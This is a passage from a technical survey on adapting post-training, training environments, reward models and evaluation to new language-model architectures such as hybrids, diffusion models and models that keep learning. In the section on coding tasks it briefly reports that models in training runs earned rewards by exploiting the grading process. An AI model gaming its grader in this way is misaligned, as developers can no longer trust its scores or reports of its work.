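| M1, 3B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 23.0 / 28.9 | 22.0 / 23.5 |
| Falcon-H1R, 7B | Qwen3, 8B | 88.1 / 77.9 | 83.1 / 65.8 |
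| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Ring-mini-2.0 | 80.0 / 79.7 | 73.7 / 74.1 |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | Ring-flash-2.0 | 90.7 / 91.0 | 86.5 / 87.0 |
| MiniMax-M1, 456B | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 86.0 / 79.8 | 76.9 / 70.0 |
| MiniMax-M1, 456B | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 86.0 / 91.4 | 76.9 / 87.5 |

Falcon-H1R's large lead over Qwen3 probably comes from its training examples. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-47B-Reasoning, also a hybrid, has more than six times as many parameters but scored only 64.6 on AIME 2024 in Chaabane and colleagues' tests. Training data also differed between M1 and the transformer it was compared with. The transformer had trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematics, while M1's whole conversion and post-training used fewer than 50 billion tokens.

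NVIDIA has since used much more reinforcement learning on its hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first attempt to scale it up, by training the model on many kinds of task at once. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), scores on a wide range of reasoning and agent tests rose steadily throughout this training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes moving software engineering tasks into a separate stage for the next model, because they took much longer to run and held up the rest. A final stage retrained only the parts of the model that predict several tokens ahead, which made those predictions considerably more accurate.

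*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds distillation from several teacher models, in which the student model generates its own answers and is trained to match the teachers' probabilities for them. A transformer could go through all of these stages too.

### Why faster sampling helps training

A hybrid model that generates long answers quickly is also faster to train with reinforcement learning. On one H100, M1 generated text about three times as fast as a Llama transformer of the same size when handling 512 requests at once with 4,096-token answers. Falcon-H1R generated 20% to 100% more tokens per second than Qwen3-8B for outputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens in larger batches.

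Suppose writing answers takes 80% of the time in each training step. If it becomes three times as fast, the whole step becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/3} \approx 2.1$$

times as fast. Developers can use the saved time for longer answers, which seem to matter a lot. With answers of at most 4,096 tokens during GRPO, M1 scored below 7.5% on AIME 2025, but with a limit of 24,000 it reached 22.5%. A changed sequence layer could therefore gain more from reasoning training than a transformer does on the same chips.

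### MiniMax-M1's stalled training

MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses about 46 billion of them for each token. One block with ordinary attention follows every seven blocks with lightning attention, a form of linear attention. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the model needs about a quarter as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. But in early reinforcement learning runs, the reward did not rise.

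The cause was a mismatch between the token probabilities computed by two programs. An inference engine generates the answers, and separate training code recomputes the probabilities for the update. Both use the same weights, so the probabilities should match, but at MiniMax their correlation was only a little over 0.9. The team compared the programs layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer, which turns the model's final internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some of the values there were very large.

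Large values are a problem because low-precision numbers are further apart at larger sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 differ by 0.125, and between 32 and 64 they differ by 0.25. If two programs add up the same terms in a different order, they may round a score to neighbouring values. The model takes the exponential of each score to get probabilities, so the token's odds could change by a factor of

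$$e^{0.125} \approx 1.13 \quad\text{or}\quad e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$$

GRPO often stops using a token in a right answer to update the model once the token's new probability exceeds 1.2 times its old one. If the training code takes the old probability from the inference engine that generated the answer, rounding differences alone can push the new probability past that limit before the model's weights have changed. The training code can avoid this by recomputing the old probability itself, but it then treats the answers as samples from a slightly different model than the one that generated them.

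MiniMax fixed the problem by using 32-bit numbers in the output layer. The correlation rose to about 0.99 and stayed there, and the reward began to rise.

The team had not seen this problem in smaller transformers, but linear attention may not have caused it. MiniMax-M1 was also much larger than those models and used mixture-of-experts layers, and transformers have the same kind of output layer. *Every Attention Matters* reports that similar disagreements occur in ordinary components and that mixture-of-experts layers and long answers make them worse. In extreme cases, one program gave a token a probability of 0 and the other gave it 1.

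In linear layers, errors also build up in the recurrent state. Suppose an entry in the state is 1 and each of the next 1,000 tokens adds 0.003. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so every addition rounds back to 1. With 32-bit numbers, the entry reaches 4. The Ring-linear team therefore stored the state in 32 bits. It also made the two programs match in each type of layer, and each correction made training more stable. The team could then use the engine's probabilities directly, which saved time and led to higher rewards late in training.

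Any new layer is likely to need this kind of checking. Training code processes a recurrent layer in chunks, while an inference engine generates one token at a time, and their results match exactly only without rounding. A kernel can be accurate enough for pretraining and for serving but still cause problems in reinforcement learning, which uses both the training code and the inference engine.

MiniMax also had to change the optimizer's settings. To prevent division by zero, Adam adds a small constant to the typical gradient size it divides by. Most of MiniMax-M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, but VeRL's default constant was 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, the update would be about

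$$\frac{10^{-14}}{10^{-14} + 10^{-8}} \approx 10^{-6}$$

of its intended size. MiniMax reduced the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, which brings the figure to 0.91.

GRPO's limit on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one also caused trouble. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but they were rare in the original model's output. If training raises such a word's probability from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2 and GRPO excludes the word from further updates on that batch. A word that starts at 90% can reach a ratio of at most 1.11. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch, so the rare words dropped out after the first round, an effect that was especially strong in the hybrid.

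The company's replacement, CISPO, limits the weight on each token but still lets every token contribute. MiniMax developed it while training a hybrid, but it also helped on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen transformer, where it matched DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, in half as many steps.

Once MiniMax had fixed the faults, the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent. The company doesn't say how long it took to find the faults, though that would better measure the effort of rebuilding. Later teams could start from the published fixes, although MiniMax went back to full attention for its next model.

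### Estimating an answer's probability in a diffusion model

A diffusion model can fill in the same answer in many orders, and each order may give a different probability. Suppose the answer is "blue sky" and the model fills one randomly chosen blank at a time. If it fills "blue" first, it gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and then "sky" 0.8, which multiply to 0.40. If it fills "sky" first, it gives "sky" 0.3 and then "blue" 0.9, which multiply to 0.27. The exact probability of the answer is the average of the two, 0.335. An answer of 200 tokens has about 10³⁷⁵ possible orders, so nobody can compute the average.

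Researchers usually estimate a lower bound instead, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. They blank out a random fraction $t$ of the answer, ask the model to predict the missing tokens, and scale up the result:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{blanked}} \log \pi(y_i \mid \text{visible tokens},\, x)\right]$$

For "blue sky", the possible draws are:

| Words blanked | How often | Estimated log-probability | As a probability |
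|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | −1.90 | 0.15 |
| "sky" | 1/4 | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| "blue" | 1/4 | −0.21 | 0.81 |

The log-probabilities average −1.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.33, just below the true value, but each draw is far off. If the code blanks both words for the old model and only "blue" for the new one, $r$ is 0.81 / 0.15 = 5.4, even if the two models are identical. Averaging eight draws makes the typical error about 2.8 times smaller, but requires eight passes through the model for each answer.

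In April 2025, the d1 project from UCLA and Meta published diffu-GRPO, a method that needs less computation. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the method blanks the whole answer and random parts of the prompt, so the code can read every token's probability from a single pass. For "blue sky" with the full prompt visible, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, because the method ignores how one word affects the other. Even with this rough estimate, diffu-GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model's scores by three or four points on GSM8K and more than ten on Countdown, a number puzzle. However, according to the survey, errors in the estimate can make training noisy.

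LLaDA 1.5, which followed in May 2025, adapted DPO. DPO needs four probability estimates for each pair of answers, so the errors add up. Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) reduces the error by using several draws with different amounts of blanking. It also uses the same blanks for the model and its frozen copy, so that much of the error cancels. With shared blanks, two identical models in the "blue sky" example would always give a ratio of exactly 1. Preference tuning raised LLaDA's scores by 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on the coding test HumanEval, and 4.0 on a test of following instructions.

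*LLaDA2.1* (2026) attributes the small scale of earlier experiments to noise and the amount of computation required. Its model writes one block after another, so the probability of an answer is the product of the blocks' probabilities, and only the order within each block is uncertain. The training method uses this structure to estimate the lower bound for all the blocks in a single pass at each level of blanking. The developers report that this is orders of magnitude faster and allows training on much longer texts.

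Other researchers avoid computing the probability of the whole answer. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, treat each pass as a separate decision. To estimate how much a pass helped, they let the model fill in all the remaining blanks at once and evaluate the resulting answer. To save computation, they train only on passes selected by how uncertain the model was. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) also trains on selected passes, to balance accuracy against computation.

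*GDSD* (2026) describes another group of methods that don't need the probability of an answer, though one of them, DiffusionNFT, was designed for models that produce continuous values, such as images, rather than words. A simpler option is to keep only the right answers and train on them in the ordinary way. This works for any model that can learn from text, but the model learns nothing from the wrong answers.

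The survey covers many other estimators, and the field doesn't seem to have settled on one. Even so, d1 appeared only two months after LLaDA, and *LLaDA2.1* reported training at larger scale about ten months after that. Developers could keep using the same questions, checkers and preference pairs. A laboratory with a strong diffusion model would therefore have had a rough training method almost immediately, and could have improved it while using the model.

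### Models that learn in use

A model that keeps learning in use may have no separate post-training phase, since it could receive rewards and corrections for as long as it runs. Developers could still use GRPO's formula, but the token probabilities it needs would be harder to reproduce. Suppose a model updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens, as TTT-E2E does, and writes an answer of 32,000 tokens. By the last 1,000 tokens, its weights have changed 31 times. To compute the last token's probability, the training code has to repeat all 31 updates in order. Small rounding differences, like the ones that stalled MiniMax-M1, could then build up in the weights as well as in the probabilities.

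There is little direct evidence on whether preference tuning or reasoning training works on architectures like TTT-E2E, Titans and Hope. The experiments described earlier tested prediction, recall and classification instead. The closest results come from ordinary transformers. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory published one such method, TTRL, in 2025. The model answers each test question many times without seeing the solution, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The method more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024.

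The method depends on the majority usually being right. Suppose a model gives the answers 12, 12, 12 and 15, and the correct answer is 15. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Training then pushes the only correct answer down more strongly than it pushes each wrong answer up. A person can catch such a mistake before releasing a frozen model, but a model that trains itself during use may already have based further learning on it.

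GRPO also compares several answers from the same starting point. A system that learned from every attempt, like the one Byrnes expects, would have changed slightly by its second answer. Developers could copy it before the first attempt and let each copy answer once, but they would have to decide which copy's other lessons to keep.

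## Training environments, reward models and evaluation suites

The practice tasks and checkers used in reasoning training exchange only text with the model, and so do most tests. The software sends a question or an instruction, the model replies with an answer or a command, and a program or another model scores the result. The exchange does not depend on how the model computes its replies, so a new architecture should be able to reuse nearly all of this material unchanged. Problems arise when developers measure something other than the text, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer, or when a test targets only the weaknesses of transformers.

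### One coding task from start to score

OpenEnv's *Concepts* describes a common format for training environments. The environment runs on a server, and the software that runs the model connects to it. A reset command starts a new attempt. Each step command sends one action, such as code to run, and returns the output, a numerical reward and whether the attempt has ended.

A coding task shows what happens inside an environment. In this example, a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The bug is invented, but the steps below follow *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) by Prime Intellect, a startup that builds open training tools.

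1. The software loads a task based on a real repair to a public program. It includes the bug report, the code from before the repair, and the tests that came with the repair.
2. It starts a sandbox, an isolated container with the old code installed. The new tests stay out of the model's reach.
3. A program called a harness gives the model the bug report. The model replies with commands to read files, run the program and edit the code, and the harness returns the output as text.
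4. When the model stops, the software copies in the hidden tests and runs them along with the old ones. Suppose 2 tests failed on the old code and 40 passed. The reward is 1 if all 42 now pass, and 0 otherwise.

A transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model could all attempt this task with the same software. The task can also be used to evaluate a model. Prime Intellect calls environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing", since both consist of tasks, a harness and scoring rules.

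The training update needs more than text because it uses the probability of each token the model wrote. A model might write "train" as the two tokens "t" and "rain", but a tokenizer would encode the finished word as one token. In November 2025 Prime Intellect changed its environment library to track the tokens themselves throughout a conversation. A byte model avoids this problem because a text can be represented in bytes in only one way.

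Checking bug-fixing tasks is a lot of work, but developers don't have to repeat it for each architecture. A task is useless if its tests pass before anyone fixes the bug, or still fail after the original fix. Prime Intellect checked for both faults and removed the tasks that had either one.

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
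| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Some errors survive these checks. Prime Intellect has seen models in its own training runs earn rewards by exploiting the grading process. Tests can also reject correct repairs because they require an exact error message or the name of an internal function. Checking the tests against the original repair can't reveal this fault, because the original repair always passes them. A model that solved problems in unusual ways would probably have its correct repairs rejected more often.

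### What the tasks cost

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, heard from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A simulated website costs about $20,000, and one person cited a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

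Demand for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data to other companies, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Much of this material is also available free. Prime Intellect offers about 365,000 tasks from 23 public collections in one format, including 198,000 in software engineering and 137,600 in web research. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $73 million to $730 million. Replacing them would probably cost less, because researchers generated many of the tasks automatically, but the range is a rough guide to how much a new architecture saves by using the same interface.

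Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish tasks. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* describes it as an attempt to counter the big laboratories' closed systems. OpenEnv has a similar hub and lists Meta's PyTorch team, Nvidia, Microsoft and Prime Intellect among its technical committee members. A small team with an unusual model can therefore start with public tasks, though it won't have the private ones. Laboratories pay roughly four to five times as much for an exclusive environment as for a non-exclusive one.

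Vendors sell the other environments to several customers. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot AI, which makes the hybrid Kimi K3, is reportedly a customer of the American vendor Surge AI. Moonshot may therefore already have trained a hybrid in environments first built for transformers.

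Tasks could become a larger share of training costs if a new architecture needed much less compute. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training. If a new design cut that to $240, laboratories would pay more for many tasks than for the compute to train on them.

### Reward models and unfamiliar writers

Many tasks have no tests to run. Developers then often use a reward model, which is usually a language model that they have retrained to output a score. They show it pairs of answers and adjust it so that the better answer scores higher. The scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the probability that the first answer is better:

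$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%.

A reward model takes text as input, so it can score answers from any architecture, but it may score answers from an unfamiliar source badly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on questions with one good answer and, usually, three bad ones, drawn from 20 models and some human writers. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from a single model, Tulu 3. Reward models' scores on the mixed test had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they chose among Tulu 3's answers.

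Training with the scores was less reliable. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Decent reward models from Tulu 3's own lineage raised its average on nine tests from 54.1 to around 60. Reward models based on a different post-trained version of Llama often failed to help, even when they had top scores on the mixed test, although both lines came from the same original Llama model and used the same tokenizer. Training may be less reliable because reinforcement learning searches for answers the reward model overrates, while choosing among 16 ordinary answers gives the reward model fewer chances to go wrong.

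Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the training recipe for a good reward model rather than the reward model itself. Developers of a new architecture would then train a copy of their new model on existing preference pairs, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

Other experiments had more success with unrelated reward models. In *HumblePRM* (2026), small reward models based on Qwen trained a Gemma model, which has a different tokenizer and was pretrained on different text. On ambiguous images, a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning raised Gemma's accuracy from 59.0% to 63.6%. One that scored only the outcome lowered it to 55.4%, apparently by making Gemma too confident. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), adapting a reward model to a Llama model's answers also made it better at training a Mistral model, by up to 4.8 points on a chat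 test.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured how closely a reward's scores matched true accuracy during training. The researchers first calibrated the reward on answers from four models, so that about 70% of the answers it rated 70% likely to be correct would be correct. They then used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers, the reward's ratings differed from the true accuracy by an average of about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for an alternative method, and this error didn't grow as the model changed.

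However, a reward model's accuracy does depend on which model wrote the answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of reward models derived from DPO drops by up to 7% on another model's answers. All of this evidence comes from changing the model family, not the architecture. A hybrid trained on the same text as a transformer probably writes much like it, so reward models should work about as well on its answers. A system that didn't learn from human text could write very differently.

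### Judges that prefer their own family

Developers also ask ordinary chat models to compare two answers, to test models and to make preference pairs. These AI judges tend to favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers by smaller models from the same families, collecting 9,312 judgments. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

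| Family of the answer | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing different judges' ratings of the same family. Comparing a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of others would be misleading. Qwen's judge would look very biased and Yi's almost fair, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

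Much of judges' preference for text from their own model family seems to come from familiarity. Judges gave each token a typical probability of 0.50 in their own family's text and 0.25 in other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. Hiding the models' names may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

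Judges differ in whether they favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds this bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while the Qwen judge was harsher on its own.

A new architecture has no judge models from its own family at first, so it could lose a few points to an established rival when the judge comes from the rival's family. The average effect in Awuni and colleagues' study was 6.7 points, while neighbouring models on one popular leaderboard typically differed by about 1 point. Developers can avoid most of the problem by using judges unrelated to either model. They should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because reversing the order changed the winner 55% of the time.

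### Comparing loss across vocabularies

Developers often compare early versions of a design by their loss. This doesn't work if the models have different tokenizers, because a longer token is harder to predict but covers more text. Converting the loss to bits per byte makes the figures comparable:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

Suppose three models read the same text:

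| Model | Loss per token or byte | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token model | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Second token model | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Byte model | 0.43 | 1 | 0.62 |

The second model predicts best despite having the highest raw loss, and the byte model's raw loss makes it look far better than it is. The correction is easy, but someone who forgets it could choose the wrong design.

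### Multiple-choice scores for diffusion models

Small models often can't write a usable answer to an exam question, so developers compute the probability of each option and count the most probable one as the model's choice. A left-to-right model needs one pass per option. For a diffusion model, developers usually estimate the lower bound described earlier, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate takes at least 256 samples. A question with four options would then need at least 1,024 passes instead of 4.

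Estimates that use little compute can make a model look much worse. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026) proposes a different estimator that beat a single random sample by 23.6% on a set of science questions, using the same 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model and similar compute. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that even accurate bounds may mislead, because the gap between the bound and the true value varies by type of diffusion model. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) describes models that do worse on likelihood but write better text, partly because they can correct their own mistakes.

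*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text. The usual bound on this probability assumes that the model fills blanks in random order, but most large diffusion models use a fixed rule, such as filling the position with the most confident prediction. Under such a rule, each text can be generated in only one order, so *DUEL* replays the generation, inserts the correct token at each step and multiplies the tokens' probabilities.

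In the earlier "blue sky" example, if the model's rule fills in "blue" first, the exact probability is 0.40, while the bound gives about 0.33. When Turok and colleagues rescored LLaDA's multiple-choice answers with exact probabilities, accuracy rose on all six tests, by up to 9.7 points, without any change to the model.

The scoring method also affects how much compute diffusion appears to need. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. When scored with the usual bound, a diffusion model needed 17.8 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to reach the same loss. With exact scoring, the same models needed 12.8 times as much. Changes to the design reduced this to 7.8 times for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of 4.

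Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell is a senior author of both papers, so an independent check of these results would be useful. The scaling study calculates its exact scores as if the model filled one position at a time, whereas diffusion's speed comes from filling several at once. Still, a laboratory that relied on the old figure could have dismissed diffusion partly because of a measurement error.

### Tests of exact recall

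The choice of tests also depends on the models available at the time. If nearly all of the 70 models that guided the Olmo 3 team's choice were transformers, two tests that looked redundant might give very different results for a new architecture.

Exact recall is the clearest example, because a linear-attention layer's state has a fixed size. In the earlier example with two-number keys, the state (3, 5) held 3 under (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), and taking its dot product with either key returns the value stored under that key. Now suppose the model stores 2 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8).

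| Lookup | Correct value | Plain linear attention | With erasing first, as in Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 3 | 4.2 | 0.72 |
| Second key | 5 | 6.6 | 1.96 |
| Third key | 2 | 7.8 | 2 |

Plain linear attention now gets all three values wrong. Erasing the state's old answer for the third key makes the newest value correct but damages the older ones. With keys of length 128, one state can keep at most 128 unrelated pairs fully separate. Standard attention keeps every key and value, so it doesn't have this limit.

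In an associative-recall test, the model gets a list of pairs, such as names and phone numbers, and must give the number that goes with one name. Developers can lengthen the list until the model fails. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* reports that Nvidia's pure Mamba models lagged behind the transformer on a phone-book test of this kind.

Common tests can miss such failures. Goldstein and colleagues' converted model did well on MMLU, and TTT-E2E was good at predicting text, but both did badly on tests that depend on details in long texts. MiniMax's standard tests missed a weakness in combining several facts. A model can also pass a test of finding a single planted fact and still fail when it has to track many.

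Researchers know about this weakness, so they can now add recall tests to any suite. A less familiar design may have weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for. A byte model might struggle with words that its patches divide awkwardly, and a diffusion model might struggle with long answers in which an early mistake affects everything else.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

Testers normally assume that answering a question leaves the model unchanged. If a model learns in use, its score depends on how they run the test. Suppose such a model starts with 50% accuracy and improves steadily to 70% over 1,000 questions, averaging 60%. If the tester restores the original weights before each question, the score is 50%. If ten copies answer 100 questions each, a common way to save time, the average is about 51%.

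All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Restoring the weights measures what the model knew beforehand, while the long run also measures how quickly it learns. OpenEnv's reset command restarts only the environment, so a tester would have to save the model's weights separately. The tester would also have to record the order of the questions and avoid giving the model the same exam twice. These changes need little new software, but new scores would not be directly comparable with old ones.

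### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

GRPO learns from a task only if some attempts earn more reward than others. With a pass rate of $p$ and $n$ attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For 16 attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance that the attempts differ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 15% |
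| 99.9% | 2% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. Some attempts still fail at that point, but harder tasks may teach the model more.

A collection that suits today's models could therefore be nearly useless for a much weaker or stronger one. Developers can go back to older, easier tasks for a weaker model. The brain-like system that Byrnes expects might be a harder case, because these environments give written instructions. The system would fail them all until it could read, and until then its developers would need something closer to a simulated world or a set of games.

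A much stronger model would pass almost all existing tasks. Its few remaining failures might come mostly from faulty tests that reject correct work, and training on those would teach it to match the tests' quirks. It would need harder tasks, and the people Barber and Denain consulted describe quality control as the main obstacle to producing tasks in large numbers. That obstacle could slow a new architecture's progress after it had overtaken existing models, when buying more chips would no longer be enough. But a model that strong could probably help write its own tasks, and ChinaTalk suggests that developers can already use GPT-6 Astra to build some environments instead of buying them.

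## Companies that replaced standard attention in production models

Several companies have released models that replace standard attention, which provides some evidence about what delays a new architecture. MiniMax adopted linear attention, returned to full attention and then switched to a third design within 17 months. Alibaba and Moonshot AI adopted linear attention in 2025 and have kept it. All of these models still predict the next token and keep their weights fixed in use, so they provide little evidence about diffusion models, byte models or models that keep learning.

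### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025, *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) described MiniMax's first hybrid, a model that used linear attention in most layers. *MiniMax-M1* added reasoning training to the same design. In the table, the dates for M2.5 and M2.7 come from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, and the details of M3 come from a survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

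| Date | Model | Parameters | Used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Linear in seven of every eight layers |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | 46 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion | Full in all 62 layers |
| February and March 2026 | M2.5 and M2.7 | 230 billion | 10 billion | The same |
| June 2026 | M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |

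Sun, who led M2's pretraining, mainly blames poor tests for the return to full attention. MiniMax's first hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks at the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. The team designed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun didn't know whether the substitute test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed.

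Better tests use harder tasks, which need far more compute to show a statistically clear difference between two designs. Sun adds that an experiment on last month's data mixture might give the opposite result on this month's. The company's accounts don't include scores for the multi-hop weakness, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

Sun's other reasons concern software. Many linear-attention layers spend most of their time moving data, even during training. Formulas in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) suggest that this is still true of Moonshot's newer kernels. With a state 128 numbers wide and chunks of 64 tokens (an assumed length), they give

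$$\frac{12 \times 64^3 + 8 \times 64^2 \times 128 + 6 \times 64 \times 128^2}{8 \times 64^2 + 22 \times 64 \times 128} \approx 64$$

operations per byte, when an H100 could do about 295.

Sun lists three problems with serving linear attention. It is more sensitive than full attention to low-precision storage. It needs a good way to do prefix caching, because conversations often reuse earlier text. And nobody had settled how to combine it with speculative decoding. Sun says that "all of these seem solvable". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, repeats all three problems. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, regards them as limits of existing implementations rather than of every efficient form of attention.

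That was right about two of them, prefix caching and speculative decoding. SGLang announced support for both in hybrid models in December 2025, about two months after M2 came out. Precision is still awkward, and SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K3 stores its recurrent state as 32-bit numbers.

### The failed conversion to sliding windows

MiniMax also tried a simpler change for M2, restricting some of a partly trained model's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. According to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch*, the team chose this partly because it needed much less engineering than other efficient designs. The team tried many arrangements and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows some of the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The last three rows are for models that had also trained on example answers.

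| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating a rare language from reference material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

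The sliding-window model was better on the retail test and one search test, so LMSYS overstates the problem when it describes every variant as extremely poor on agent tasks. The clearest losses are on long texts.

Sun's explanation is that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant information, and later training can hardly move that function elsewhere. The team could have left those heads unchanged, but thought it nearly impossible to identify them all by hand. The search used for Jet-Nemotron automates a similar selection for whole layers, though only in small models.

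Sliding windows keep ordinary keys and values and need little new software, so better tools wouldn't have made this experiment succeed. Its failure isn't evidence against linear attention, or against sliding windows in a model trained with them from the start.

### Sparse attention in M3

M3 still stores every key and value but reads only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small added component, the index, that chooses which ones. The index compares the current token with every earlier one and gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its best match. The model then applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the current block. Picking the top 16 blocks has no useful gradient, so ordinary training can't adjust the index. The team instead trained the index's scores to match the attention weights in the main layer.

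For a test model with 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads, Lai and colleagues calculate 28.4 times less attention arithmetic at a million tokens. With $N$ = 1,048,576 and index vectors of length 128, their formula gives

$$\frac{2 \times 64 \times 128 \times N}{4 \times 128 \times N + 4 \times 64 \times 128 \times 2048} \approx 28.4$$

The first term in the denominator is the index, which still processes every earlier token. It accounts for about 89% of the remaining arithmetic and limits the saving to a factor of 32, however long the text is.

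The team compared this design with full attention in 109-billion-parameter models, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One sparse model used the design almost from the start of training, and another switched to it from full attention for the last 400 billion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
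| HumanEval | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

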